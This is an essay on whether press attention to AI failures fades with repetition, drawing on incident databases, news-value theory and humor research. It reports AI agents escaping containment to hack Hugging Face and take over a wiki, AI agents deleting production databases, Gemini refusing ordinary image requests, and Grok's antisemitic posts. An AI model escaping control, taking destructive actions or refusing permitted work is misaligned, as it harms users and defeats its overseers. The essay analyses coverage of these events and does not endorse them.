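The 40% drop in reports between the Replit deletion and the similar PocketOS deletion doesn't show that coverage fell. At least a dozen outlets covered PocketOS, so its three reports are a small sample, and one volunteer could add the two reports that separate it from Replit in an afternoon. The Hugging Face figure quadrupled in six days, from the three reports that the AI Incident Database's *ExploitGym* page displayed on July 24, so the date of the count matters as much as the event. The gap between Grok and the two deletions is large enough to take seriously, and one would expect it given Grok's famous owner and public praise of Hitler. But the episodes are of different kinds, so the gap doesn't show whether attention has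 waned.

AIM's pages list the articles behind each entry, which should allow a better comparison. The main page on Grok, the OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025), appears to list several hundred articles, judging by the length of the list. This suggests a far larger response than AIID's 34 reports do.

Of the first 31 articles on the list, 25 date from July 6 and 7, before Grok praised Hitler. Most of those 25 are about an earlier round of replies, in which Grok criticized Democrats and Hollywood's "Jewish executives." Nine of the 31 are about other matters. Six cover Grok's comments on the Texas floods, two cover its remarks on Musk and Jeffrey Epstein, and one covers its failure to recognize a clip from a *Hunger Games* film. A single TechCrunch headline appears five times, once on a political forum. Without those nine articles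 and the repeats, 17 of the 31 would remain. The first 31 are not a random sample of the list, so the proportion may be different further down, where more articles about the Hitler posts presumably appear.

AIM also splits long stories into separate entries. It adds articles to an entry for only four days after the event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. For example, the OECD's *Grok 4 AI Criticized for Biased and Harmful Outputs* contains three articles from Serbian and Croatian outlets, dated July 17 to 21, and one of them is about a planned chatbot for children.

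The division was much worse for the Hugging Face attack, which has eight entries. The first, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated July 21. The last, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), is dated September 6 and adds that OpenAI's agents had posted more than 18,000 messages on a German programming site. Some of the entries in between, such as the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), cover new disclosures, but others seem to repeat the same story.

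To prevent this, AIM compares the summary of each new event with existing ones, and a language model decides whether any of the closest matches belong together. The summaries of the Hugging Face attack may have been too inconsistent for that to work. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) correctly dates the attack to July 11 to 13, but the OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates it to July 22. According to one summary, no customer data was stolen, while the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) mentions the removal of data and four more victims.

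AIM's count of incidents therefore rises when the press covers one story for a long time, so part of the growth in 2026 may come from longer coverage rather than more failures. Longer coverage is also relevant to whether attention is waning. New clusters of articles about the Hugging Face attack were still forming almost seven weeks after OpenAI's admission, whereas the known spillover from Grok's posts consists of three articles within two weeks. New disclosures kept the Hugging Face story going, so a more attentive press can't be the only reason for the difference.

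### What a proper comparison would need

A sound study would begin with a list of failures compiled without using the news. Both databases contain only what the press or other publications reported, so a failure that every editor ignored would be missing from them. This gap is serious because complete silence would be the strongest form of habituation. The number of failures recorded each year depends on both how many occur and what share of them gets reported. As more people use AI systems, the number of failures probably grows, so the recorded number can rise even while the share reported falls. Court filings and company incident logs would help to estimate how many failures occur. California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported only a minority of its losses of control, which suggests how far the public record may fall short of the actual number.

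The study would then need a fixed set of outlets, so that an increase in websites that copy articles is not mistaken for growing interest. It would remove reprints, follow each episode for the same number of days, and record where each story ran and how long it was. The denominator, all AI articles in the same outlets, could come from Media Cloud, the archive the Tow Center used to count early stories about ChatGPT. Search data would be useful as a separate series, because it measures public curiosity rather than editors' decisions.

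Severity needs scores from people who have not seen how much coverage each episode received. With those in hand, the test could take this form:

log(articles) = a + b × (number of earlier episodes of the same kind) + c × severity + d × log(all AI articles that month)

The coefficient b would measure any habituation. If b were −0.1, each earlier episode would reduce the expected number of articles by about 10%. If b were zero, repetition would make no difference. A positive b would mean that each case made the next one bigger news, as seems to have happened in the autumn of 2026. The model would also need to account for the company's fame and competing news. Estimating b with any precision would require many more episodes than a handful of chatbot scandals and deletions.

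Existing research covers parts of this question. The OECD's study of trends tracks coverage over time, but by theme rather than by repeated failure. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) classifies coverage much more carefully, using the MIT Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier schemes for sorting AI risks by cause and subject. But it compares countries, and American outlets of different political leanings. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has addressed a similar question in a preliminary look at how long media interest in incidents lasts and how bias may shape the reporting. That work relies on AIID's own data, so its results depend on when submitters stopped searching for coverage.

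## Why would a repeated failure lose its news value, and when does it regain it?

Researchers who study the press have two opposite accounts of how repetition affects news coverage. In one, a repeated event surprises people less and so gets less coverage. In the other, a big event makes editors more likely to report similar ones, at least for a while. None of the studies behind these accounts was about AI, so they apply to chatbots and agents only by analogy.

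### What editors look for

News values are the properties that make editors choose an event as news. Galtung and Ruge listed twelve in *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965). By their account, an event is more likely to become news if it unfolds between one edition and the next, is large, has a clear meaning, or matters to the audience. It also helps if the event fits what people expect, is surprising or rare, continues a story already in the news, or balances the day's other items. The remaining values are that the event involves a powerful country, elite people or identifiable individuals, or that it is bad.

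Galtung and Ruge argued that editors pick the most surprising events from those that already make sense to their audience. Sydney met both conditions, because a machine that wants to be alive was familiar from science fiction but unexpected in a Microsoft search engine. Repetition removes the surprise, and Galtung and Ruge thought that events "continuing and repetitive at regular and short intervals" attracted much less attention.

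*What Is News?* (Harcup and O'Neill, 2001) revised the list of news values, and Harcup and O'Neill (2016) updated it for the digital age. The newer version has 15 values, and most published stories have at least one of them, according to the textbook page *News Values*. The values include exclusivity, entertainment and follow-up (a story on a subject already in the news).

Sydney was the first notorious chatbot after ChatGPT's release. Grok's alleged Holocaust denial in November 2025 was about the fifth case in a series that began with Tay. The ratings below are rough judgments.

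| News value | Sydney, February 2023 | Grok, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | High: a search engine declared its love | Low: Grok had praised Hitler four months earlier |
| Exclusivity | High: reporters had their own transcripts | Low: Grok's replies on X are public |
| Entertainment | High: much of it was funny | Low |
| Clear meaning | Low: readers could find it sinister or silly | High |
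| Elite people | Moderate: Microsoft's executives | High: Elon Musk |
| Negativity | Moderate | High |
| Follow-up | High: the chatbot race was already news | High: the EU was already asking X about Grok |

The fifth case was no longer surprising and was much less funny than the first, but it was more serious and easier to interpret. Galtung and Ruge's theory allows for such trade-offs. They imagined scoring each event from 0 to 12, with one point for each factor, and proposed that events with higher scores are more likely to be covered. They also proposed that an event weak on one factor must be strong on another to make the news.

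Suppose an event needs at least six points to be covered, the threshold they used as an example. The eleven factors other than surprise can combine in 2,048 ways. A surprising event already has one point, so it needs only five of these factors and reaches the threshold in 1,486 combinations, or 73%. A familiar event needs six and reaches it in 1,024, or 50%. Repetition therefore makes coverage less likely but does not rule it out. These percentages only illustrate the logic, because real factors are not equally common or equally important.

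If this is right, familiar failures that still make the news will tend to involve something more, such as a famous owner or a worse offense. Grok's posts involved both. Reported failures would also look increasingly serious over the years, even if the failures themselves stayed the same, because editors would drop the milder repeats.

The theory has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. Galtung and Ruge described their factors as common-sense psychology and had no observations of journalists at work. They tested some of their hypotheses on 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers about crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They coded details such as the rank of the people mentioned and whether events were positive or negative, but not how surprising the events were. A later critique, *International News*, argued that the theory as a whole might be impossible to disprove. One reason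 to agree is that the theory lets strength in one factor make up for weakness in another, so some other factor can usually explain why a familiar story made the front page.

### How a public problem becomes boring

Downs (1972) argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* that the American public's interest in most domestic crises rises and then gives way to boredom, with little relation to changes in the problem itself. He was writing about whole issues, not single events. His five stages, reproduced in the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), only partly fit the reaction to chatbots.

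- **Pre-problem stage.** The problem exists, often at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. The complaint about Sydney that a user in India posted in November 2022 belongs here.
- **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events frighten the public, which also believes that somebody can solve the problem soon. The months after Sydney brought an open letter, hearings in Congress and Microsoft's assurance to senators that it had quickly fixed the fault.
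- **Realizing the cost.** People discover that a solution would take away something many of them enjoy. Bing's testers reached this point within days, when they complained about the limits on their conversations.
- **Gradual decline of interest.** Some people become discouraged, some find the problem too threatening to think about, and others get bored. Meanwhile a newer issue takes over.
- **Post-problem stage.** Interest returns in spasms and stays higher on average than before the discovery. Institutions set up during the alarm usually survive it.

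Boredom, the reaction closest to habituation, is only one of the three causes of decline in the fourth stage. Discouragement is another, and a count of articles would not distinguish between them. A reader who thinks no government will ever restrain xAI may stop following stories about Grok but remain as angry as before.

Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle. Those that do tend to hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful group, and lack any lasting excitement. Urban riots were his example of an exciting problem, and they held the public's attention for as long as television showed them every night. Chatbot insults in 2023 fit the first two conditions, since few people suffered from them and millions wanted the products. They fit the third poorly, because AI systems have gone on producing new and dramatic failures.

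The cycle is also hard to test because its stages have no fixed length. The alarm of autumn 2026 could be a second discovery of the problem or a brief return of interest during the final stage.

*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the public getting bored. It treats public attention as a scarce resource. Newspapers, legislatures and other public arenas have a limited "carrying capacity," so problems compete for space and need sustained drama to keep it. *Celebrity status* quotes a summary of the resulting hierarchy, in which a few problems are famous, a larger number survive through the work of activists and professionals, and most remain on the margins.

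A chatbot scandal could therefore get less coverage because it happened in the same week as a war. Hilgartner and Bosk also allowed for weariness. *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* explains that they thought campaigners had to keep finding new ways to connect their cause with current events, because redundant messages saturate an arena. Crowding out and saturation require different evidence. A study of crowding out would have to measure the rest of the news, but the OECD's finding that harm has kept a roughly steady share of AI coverage covers only news about AI.

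### The mathematics of one story's decline

Wu and Huberman (2007), in *Novelty and Collective Attention*, measured how quickly a single story loses its audience. They used Digg, a website where people submitted news stories and voted for them with "diggs." Popular stories moved to the front page, and the researchers tracked 1,110 of these minute by minute. Their model is:

N(t) = (1 + r(t) × X(t)) × N(t − 1)

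Here t is the number of minutes since the story reached the front page, and N(t) is the number of people who know about it, which the researchers measured by counting the story's diggs. X(t) is the fraction by which that audience would grow in a minute if the story stayed fresh, and it is a random positive number. The novelty factor, r(t), starts at 1 and falls toward zero. When r(t) is near zero, the story stops spreading, however many people already know about it.

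The data fit this curve:

r(t) ∝ e^(−0.4 × t^0.4)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to," and e is a constant, about 2.718. The first 0.4 sets how fast novelty declines. The second, the exponent on t, makes the curve a "stretched" exponential, which drops steeply at first and then flattens. With an exponent of 1, novelty would fall by the same percentage every minute.

After an hour, t is 60, and 60^0.4 is about 5.14. Multiplying by 0.4 gives 2.06, and e^(−2.06) is about 0.13, so the curve has fallen to about 13% of its starting height.

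Wu and Huberman's half-life of 69 minutes is the time by which half of the total area under the curve has accumulated. The curve itself drops to half its starting height much sooner, in about four minutes. In the model, the area under the curve determines how much a story grows, so an average story completes half of its eventual growth, on a logarithmic scale, in a little over an hour.

The study calls the decline habituation, but its curve also includes the effect of page design. New stories pushed old ones off Digg's front page after an hour or two, so votes would have slowed even if readers had remained interested. *An individual-based model of collective attention* (2009) found the same sudden burst and slow decline in 1,137 Digg stories from July 2007. This confirms the shape of the curve but doesn't show how much of the decline came from lost interest and how much from placement.

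The pace of public attention has also changed. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (2019) examined the 50 most used hashtags on Twitter, sampled every hour from about 43 billion tweets, and found that peaks in their use had become steeper and more frequent. If the trend has continued, attention to a story in 2026 would rise and fall faster than in 2023 whatever the subject, so a shorter burst of attention for a later chatbot wouldn't show that people had tired of chatbots.

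These studies are about interest in one story, whereas the question about AI misbehavior is about a series. The difference is clearer in symbols:

attention to episode n after time t = A(n) × r(t)

A(n) is the size of the initial reaction to the nth episode, and r(t) is the rate at which that reaction fades. Habituation to AI failures would be a fall in A from one episode to the next. Wu and Huberman's curve can't show such a fall because they set r to 1 at the start of every story, large or small. Each new episode also restarts t at zero. The peaks in coverage of Sydney and of Grok's July posts lasted about equally long, so their r(t) looks similar, but this gives no information about A.

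### When one event makes the next one bigger

The opposite account comes from a 1995 theory by the communication researchers Kepplinger and Habermeier. As *When it Rains, it Pours* (2023) describes it, a key event lowers the threshold that similar events must pass to become news, which sets off a "news wave" of increased coverage. Editors return to past cases, give new ones more space and make both look more like the key event. Readers may then conclude that such events have become more common, even if only the reporting has changed.

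Kepplinger and Habermeier examined coverage of AIDS, earthquakes and truck accidents before and after three key events. Earthquakes are an especially useful case because news coverage can't cause them. If the number of earthquake stories rises without a rise in earthquakes, the change must have come from the newsrooms.

Ordinary earthquakes also get little news coverage. Le Texier, Pécout and Grasland found in *Seismic risk* that 32 newspapers devoted 71% of their earthquake news in 2015 to three of the year's 1,559 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more. If coverage of AI failures follows the same pattern, the average number of articles per episode mostly reflects a few heavily covered episodes, and the median would better describe a typical one.

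In 2014, Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave introduced the broader idea of a media storm, a sudden, large and lasting rise in coverage, whatever its cause. The storms they found in the New York Times lasted 16 days on average, and people responded strongly to them in their online searches.

In their 2026 book *Catching Fire in the News*, Boydstun and three other researchers compare pairs of similar events, only one of which became a media storm. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* gives the example of two young environmental activists. Greta Thunberg appeared in 144 stories in her peak week in 2019, while Mari Copeny, who campaigned over the polluted water in Flint, Michigan, appeared in seven in her peak week in 2016. The book attributes storms to "heat" (the drama of the event), "fuel" (a political and cultural setting in which it resonates) and "oxygen" (space in the news combined with attention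 from outside it).

Repetition has opposite effects on two of these ingredients. The diagram *Media Storm Fire Triangle* lists unexpectedness under heat and recent coverage of similar events under fuel. A tenth deleted database would be less surprising than the first, but it might get more coverage if the ninth had just been widely reported. Oxygen resembles Hilgartner and Bosk's carrying capacity. Boydstun told UC Davis that news outlets had moved quickly from event to event since January 2025, which left less oxygen for any one story. Grok's July posts therefore faced more competition for coverage than Sydney had.

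Boydstun, Laufer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Coding Protocols for Heat, Fuel, and Oxygen* that they scored each event in the book after reading news articles, social media posts and, where relevant, Google search data. Those sources partly measure the attention that the scores are supposed to explain, so a researcher who has seen how big a story became may rate its heat, fuel and oxygen too highly.

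Media storms can affect governments as well as readers. *The Nonlinear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues, 2017) compared US news with congressional hearings from 1996 to 2006 and found that one additional story had a greater effect on Congress's attention during a storm than at other times. A small AI failure during a storm might therefore get the attention of lawmakers who would have ignored it before the storm.

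Heavy coverage of one event doesn't always carry over to the next. *The event centered nature of global public spheres* studied newspapers in Germany, India, South Africa and the United States from 2012 to 2019 and found that climate coverage quickly returned to its earlier patterns after each UN climate conference. But editors know the conference dates in advance, so the comparison with an unexpected break-in is loose.

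### What each account predicts for the next incident

| | Fading novelty | Key event or storm |
|---|---|---|
| Next incident of the same kind and severity | Less coverage | More coverage, if it comes soon |
| Minor incidents | The first to disappear from the news | Editors report cases they would once have ignored |
| Older incidents | Remain forgotten | Reporters return to them |
| What brings attention back | A new kind of failure, graver harm or a famous name | A major event of a similar kind |

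Novelty and the other news values explain coverage from 2023 to 2025 better than key events do. If Replit's deletion in July 2025 had been a key event, it should have drawn attention to the Gemini CLI deletion a few days later, but that case received little. The front-page story that November about Chinese hackers using Claude also didn't bring much coverage to the later attack on Mexican government agencies. Both later cases had other disadvantages, such as the small loss in the Gemini case and the little-known sources of the Mexican story.

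The idea that reactions simply fade with repetition doesn't fit those years either. Governments reacted more strongly to Grok in July 2025 than to Sydney, even though hostile chatbots were no longer new. Galtung and Ruge's trade-off explains this better, because the gravity of the posts and Musk's fame could make up for the lost surprise.

The coverage of autumn 2026 looks more like a news wave. Trivial cases such as the false murder tip in Philadelphia became national stories, and a cabinet member repeated speculation that AI had caused ordinary computer outages. Over the summer, coverage had grown far more than the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's count of incidents. Kepplinger and Habermeier's theory predicts roughly this mismatch between events and reporting. The example is imperfect, though, because companies were also searching their records and disclosing cases that reporters could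 not have known about before.

Greater severity can also be mistaken for renewed novelty. The attack on Hugging Face was both a new kind of failure and worse than anything a chatbot had said, so its coverage in July can be explained without assuming that the press had lowered its threshold for coverage. The attempts on the website of Library and Archives Canada are better evidence of a lowered threshold. They happened earlier and failed, but still received national coverage once they became known in September. Neither novelty nor severity explains that coverage well, although a government target would have had some news value at any time.

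Both mechanisms could operate, on different timescales. Habituation should build up with the total number of past episodes, whereas the effect of a media storm should fade within weeks or months of the last big one. A statistical test that counts only earlier episodes would mix the two, so it should also measure how much coverage similar failures received in the preceding few weeks. The most useful cases would be minor failures that come to light after the storm has passed. If another false tip to the police went unreported then, the storm would be the most likely reason the Philadelphia tip made the news.

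## Do jokes and party politics take the place of alarm?

An AI failure that no longer surprises anyone can still make the news if it is funny, or if one political camp can use it against another. Such stories keep the failure in public view, but a reader who laughs at a chatbot or resents its owner's politics may never wonder whether anyone can control the technology. Research on humor suggests that jokes help news of a problem spread but make the problem seem less important. Accusations of political bias seem to redirect alarm more than they reduce it.

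### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google announced it would bring AI Overviews to all its US users. These summaries are written by a language model and appear above the search results. Within about two weeks, one had advised putting glue on pizza to make the cheese stick, another had suggested gasoline for spaghetti, and a third had put the number of white American presidents at 17, according to Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback*. The newsletter's writer confirmed that Google was also recommending that people eat one to three rocks a day.

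The answers made international headlines. Platformer wrote that the affair "felt funnier than it did scary" at the time. The journalist Katie Notopoulos ate a pizza with glue on it for an article.

Some of the errors the public joked about had themselves come from jokes, which the software summarized as advice. According to Google's post *AI Overviews*, the summaries rely on highly ranked web pages, so most mistakes come from a misread question or a bad source. Hardly anyone had searched for how many rocks to eat, and one of the few pages on the subject was a satirical article from The Onion that a maker of geological software had copied onto its website. The glue advice came from a discussion forum, where such posts are often sarcastic.

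Many of the most popular screenshots were fake. Google said its product had never given the dangerous answers people were sharing about depression, smoking during pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. Platformer argued that the fakes hardly mattered, because once Google's product had recommended eating rocks, almost any bad answer was believable. But they do matter for measuring the reaction, since some of the most alarming examples never happened.

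Google made more than a dozen changes to its AI overviews, such as limiting the use of satire and potentially misleading forum posts. It also reported that overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million of the unique queries that produced them. This figure is not an error rate, because the policies cover harmful and obscene material, and an absurd answer may be neither.

### Why some failures are funny

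Benign violation theory offers one explanation for this kind of laughter. McGraw and Warren (2010) proposed that people are amused when something seems wrong and acceptable at the same time. An offense can seem acceptable because a second norm permits it, because the observer doesn't care much about the norm it breaks, or because it is distant, meaning that it happened long ago, happened to someone else or is hypothetical.

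The first of the paper's five experiments tested whether people laugh at moral offenses. Sixty-six people on a university campus read pairs of short stories. In one pair, a dying father tells his son to do whatever he wishes with the father's remains, and the son either snorts the ashes or buries them. Readers reported laughing at 44% of the offensive versions and 5% of the harmless ones. In 27% of cases, they both laughed at an offensive version and judged the behavior wrong.

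In the second experiment, a research assistant watched 73 people read one version of the story about the ashes. Of those who could see the son's behavior as both wrong and not wrong, 44% smiled or laughed, compared with 13% of the rest.

The other three experiments varied how acceptable an offense seemed. One used a story about a man who behaves sexually toward a kitten, which either purrs or whines. Another used a story about a church that raffles off a large SUV to recruit members. It compared readers who attended church with readers who never did. In the third, students plotted two points on a graph, either far apart or close together, to give them a sense of distance or closeness, and then read about a man who has sex with a supermarket chicken before cooking it.

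| What made the offense seem more acceptable | Amused, with this condition | Amused, without it | Disgusted, with it | Disgusted, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kitten purred | 61% | 28% | 94% | 94% |
| The reader never attended church | 92% | 62% | 69% | 65% |
| The reader had plotted distant points | 73% | 39% | 86% | 83% |

In each case amusement rose sharply and disgust hardly changed. The groups were small, with 36 to 40 people reading each offensive story, and the graph task is a weak way to create distance. Still, many of the people who were amused were also disgusted, which is evidence against treating laughter as the opposite of disapproval.

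The theory fits the AI episodes fairly well. Few people would really put glue on a pizza. The video-game name "MechaHitler" made Grok's praise of Hitler sound cartoonish to people it had not attacked. The Ringer's *Elon Musk's Grok Has Lost Its Non-Sentient Mind* describes at first mistaking the screenshots for parody, including one in which Grok produced "Heil Hitler" on behalf of hedgehogs. Jewish readers and the commentator about whom Grok had written rape fantasies had less reason to find the posts benign. Lemkin, who got his data back, could call Replit's product "Replie" and keep using it. A customer at a car-rental desk during the PocketOS outage had less reason to find the failure funny.

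This helps to explain why a joking tone in the press is weak evidence of whether alarm has faded. A writer who jokes may feel safe from this particular failure and still think it disgraceful. However, the experiments measured disgust, and participants did not have to judge how dangerous something was, so the findings may not apply to fear.

### Do jokes weaken a warning?

McGraw and Warren suggested that laughter signals to other people that a violation is okay, but their experiments did not test this. Some later work did. In *Not a Problem*, McGraw, Schiro and Fernbach (2015) used matched pairs of public service announcements, one humorous and one serious. People judged a social issue less important after the humorous version. The researchers had expected this because people associate humor with situations that aren't serious.

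Research on complaints is a closer match for what people post when an AI product fails. In *Humorous Complaining*, McGraw, Warren and Kan (2015) ran six studies using social media posts and online reviews. Humor helped people who wanted to warn, entertain or impress others, but it was less useful to people who wanted something done. In a summary on PsyPost (2015), the researchers wrote that funny complaints were less likely to bring sympathy or get the problem fixed.

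By analogy with the studies, people who mocked AI Overviews would have been good at warning other users but poor at getting Google to act. But Google responded within days, so mockery seen by millions of people cannot be useless. Those studies concern ordinary customers, and a company can ignore one witty review more easily than an international joke about its main product.

Two experiments on political comedy show more precisely how jokes affect people's response to a message. In the first, 212 undergraduates read one of four monologues by the comedian Bill Maher. Those who found the material funnier tended to like the speaker more, follow the content more closely and argue against it less. They were also more inclined to discount the message as a joke that shouldn't affect their opinions. These results are correlations, so some of the pattern could be due to people who already liked Maher.

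In the second, better-controlled experiment, 204 undergraduates read one of four versions of a text based on Chris Rock's comedy. The versions differed in how funny they were and in whether they named him as the source. Students thought about the funny and serious versions to a similar depth but discounted the funny ones more. The funny versions were no more persuasive than the serious ones at first, but their influence had grown a week later. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect, and the usual explanation is that people forget why they discounted a message before they forget its content.

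If jokes about AI work the same way, a poll taken the day after an episode would underestimate their influence. But Rock and Maher make arguments in their routines, while a picture of a pizza with glue on it contains no argument about AI. A sleeper effect may therefore preserve only the memory that Google's product was once ridiculous.

Frank, Cacciatore and colleagues, in *Wit meets wisdom*, tested how people responded to scientists who joked about AI on Twitter. Posts that combined satire with anthropomorphic humor, which treats a machine as a person, amused people most, and those who were more amused liked the scientists more. The study measured whether people found the scientists likable and legitimate, so it doesn't show whether the jokes made AI seem safer.

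### What jokes preserve

Jokes may reach more people than a serious report would. Researchers writing on Social Science Space recommended humor in public campaigns partly because people share funny material, which spreads the message beyond its first audience. A lighter tone therefore need not mean a weaker reaction overall. If a joke halved each reader's concern but reached ten times as many readers, total concern would be five times as high. These numbers are invented, and the real trade-off is unknown.

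Jokes also help people remember. The "MechaHitler" headline of September 2025 didn't need the explanation that one about "the July 8 incident" would have. But the nickname reminds people only of the praise of Hitler, not of the threats against a named person, which were arguably the more immediate danger.

The Ringer made fun of Grok at length, but used the comedy to argue for more fear. It pointed out that the posts were so "cartoonishly villainous" that anyone could recognize and dismiss them, whereas a chatbot adjusted to be 3% antisemitic would be much harder to notice and could gradually shift the opinions of millions of people. The Spectator's *Grok’s fascist screed was no one-off* also granted that the first impulse might be to laugh, then called the episode a warning. Professional commentators wrote both articles, however, and people who shared a screenshot may have seen only the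 joke.

### Gemini's images and the charge of bias

Three months before the glue pizza, another Google failure drew an angrier reaction. Early in February 2024 the company let its Gemini chatbot create pictures of people. The New York Times columnist Tufekci later recalled in *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown* that it had produced Black Nazis and female popes, and had depicted an American founding father as Black, Asian or Native American. In many cases it also refused to make images of white people.

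Raghavan, the Google executive who apologized for the feature, described two technical faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not always produce players of one ethnic group. But the tuning also applied to requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those about particular historical settings. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive. By this account, Google gave the model a reasonable instruction but failed to control its effects.

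Many critics saw a political choice in Gemini's images. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that Musk was among those who called Google "woke." Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described the images as "often downplaying or even ignoring White people" and linked to an earlier story about Gemini's refusal to show white people's achievements.

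Both readings have some support. Google chose to make Gemini's pictures diverse, so the critics were right that the tilt began with a company decision. But it presumably did not choose to depict Black soldiers in Nazi uniforms, which did not help the case for diversity.

The two Google episodes allow a rough comparison of anger with mockery. Platformer called telling people to eat rocks "obviously worse" than the historical pictures. Yet Google switched off Gemini's images of people after an outcry that was strongest among conservatives, while it kept AI Overviews running with new restrictions. This is what the research on humorous complaints would predict. But Google could do without pictures of people for a while, whereas Platformer described good AI search as a matter of survival for the company. That difference alone could explain why Google switched off the images but not AI Overviews.

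### From lost control to political allegiance

Sydney's critics in 2023 mostly asked why Microsoft had released a chatbot it could not control. After the Gemini controversy, more of the argument was about chatbots' political bias. Musk offered Grok as an alternative to "woke" competitors, and many users judged it by that promise.

Tufekci wrote that X users complained Grok was too woke because it gave accurate information about vaccines and the 2020 election. Musk then asked his followers for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" material to train it on. They sent conspiracy theories about Covid vaccines, climate change and a supposed Jewish plot to replace white people with immigrants. xAI afterward added an instruction about politically incorrect claims. Tufekci blamed that instruction for Grok's Hitler posts, while the company later blamed outdated instructions.

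Grok's posts alarmed commentators on both the right and the left. The Spectator, a conservative magazine, praised Musk for ending much of the tech industry's censorship but said that xAI's update seemed to have encouraged Grok to reject "woke" nuance. It defended the historical evidence for six million Holocaust deaths and wanted humans to steer and regulate AI. The socialist magazine Jacobin, in *Grok’s Antisemitic Meltdown Was Entirely Predictable*, compared Grok with Tay, blaming Tay's failure on carelessness and Grok's on design.

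Tufekci used the opposite politics of Gemini and Grok to argue that they shared a technical problem. System prompts influence a model's behavior without fully determining it, so a push in either political direction can go much further than the company wanted. Extreme output can also occur without an owner who has political aims. In an experiment she cited, an OpenAI model praised Hitler and vowed to enslave humanity after researchers gave it a little extra training on an unrelated matter.

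If this is right, replacing a biased owner with a neutral one would not be enough. Someone who sees the problem only as bias may be satisfied once a chatbot agrees with them, even if its maker still can't predict what it will do next.

People's politics can also determine whether they regard an output as a failure. When Grok 4 gave "Jews" as its one-word answer to a question about mass migration, Andrew Torba, the head of the far-right social network Gab, congratulated xAI. The usual measures of public outrage would not capture his reaction, because he was pleased.

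Government action in July 2025 addressed the concern about bias more than the one about control. On July 23, fifteen days after Grok posted praise of Hitler, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It required agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Its examples included a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, evidently Gemini, but not Grok.

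The same month, Andrew Bailey, Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, but not to xAI. He objected that chatbots had reportedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

The order was probably in preparation before July 8, so the omission of Grok doesn't prove that officials considered the posts and dismissed them. The order does show how long a political complaint can last. Google had paused Gemini's pictures 17 months earlier, and the episode was still useful enough to include in a presidential order. The glue pizza answer was more recent and, in Platformer's judgment, worse, but neither party had any reason to keep bringing it up.

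The order's wording was still broad enough to cover Grok, and Kratsios relied on it when answering Senator Rosen's questions about the chatbot's antisemitism.

### How left- and right-leaning outlets cover AI risks

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, which sorts coverage using the MIT Risk Repository, measured these political differences on a larger scale. It uses English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024, found through GDELT, a database of worldwide news. It covers six countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa.

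The search returned 921,057 links. The researchers removed aggregators and press-release services, which left 178,172 links, but they could download only 31,252 articles because of paywalls and missing pages. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the articles that mentioned an effect of AI, summarize the harmful effects and assign each to one of seven kinds of risk. The model identified 36,793 harmful effects in 12,385 articles. The researchers checked its work against samples they had coded or read themselves, and judged the summaries correct for 48 of 50 articles.

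For the United States, the study also compared 7,893 articles from 69 outlets by the outlets' political ratings on the website Media Bias/Fact Check. An article could mention several risks, so the shares for one group of outlets can add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of risk | Share of articles in left-rated outlets | Share of articles in right-rated outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
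| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-rated outlets wrote more about discrimination, a category that combines opposite complaints. They objected to Gemini's pictures of the Founding Fathers and to training on Wikipedia, which they expected to bias ChatGPT against conservatives. Left-rated outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of color, and on the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition system misidentified her.

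Coverage of malicious use was divided in the same way, with outlets differing over who might misuse AI. Those rated right-leaning warned that the government might make AI woke and remove conservative opinion from the internet, while those rated left-leaning warned that AI could promote extremist content and help conspiracy theorists make false claims of voter fraud.

Outlets rated right of center wrote about social, economic and environmental harm in 40.2% of their articles, the highest share of any group, while those rated fully right had the lowest share, so the differences don't follow a steady trend from left to right. The fully right group supplied only 5.8% of the US articles, or about 460. An 11-point gap in coverage of discrimination is too large to be chance in a group of that size, but a few prolific outlets could have produced much of it.

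Coverage also varied by country. Malicious use appeared in 38.6% of Australian articles and 31.1% of American ones. The share of articles covering discrimination and toxic content ranged from 15.5% in India to 25.9% in Israel. The study excluded most paywalled articles and all articles not in English, so these figures describe freely available English-language news better than each country's coverage as a whole.

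The study can't show that politics crowded out concern about control, because it counts the kinds of risk in AI news over the whole period and doesn't follow one episode from the first report to the partisan argument. Some of its evidence points the other way. When they covered safety failures, left-rated outlets tended to write about crude safeguards that users could easily break. Right-rated outlets wrote more about AI that might escape human control or wipe out humanity, in addition to covering wokeness.

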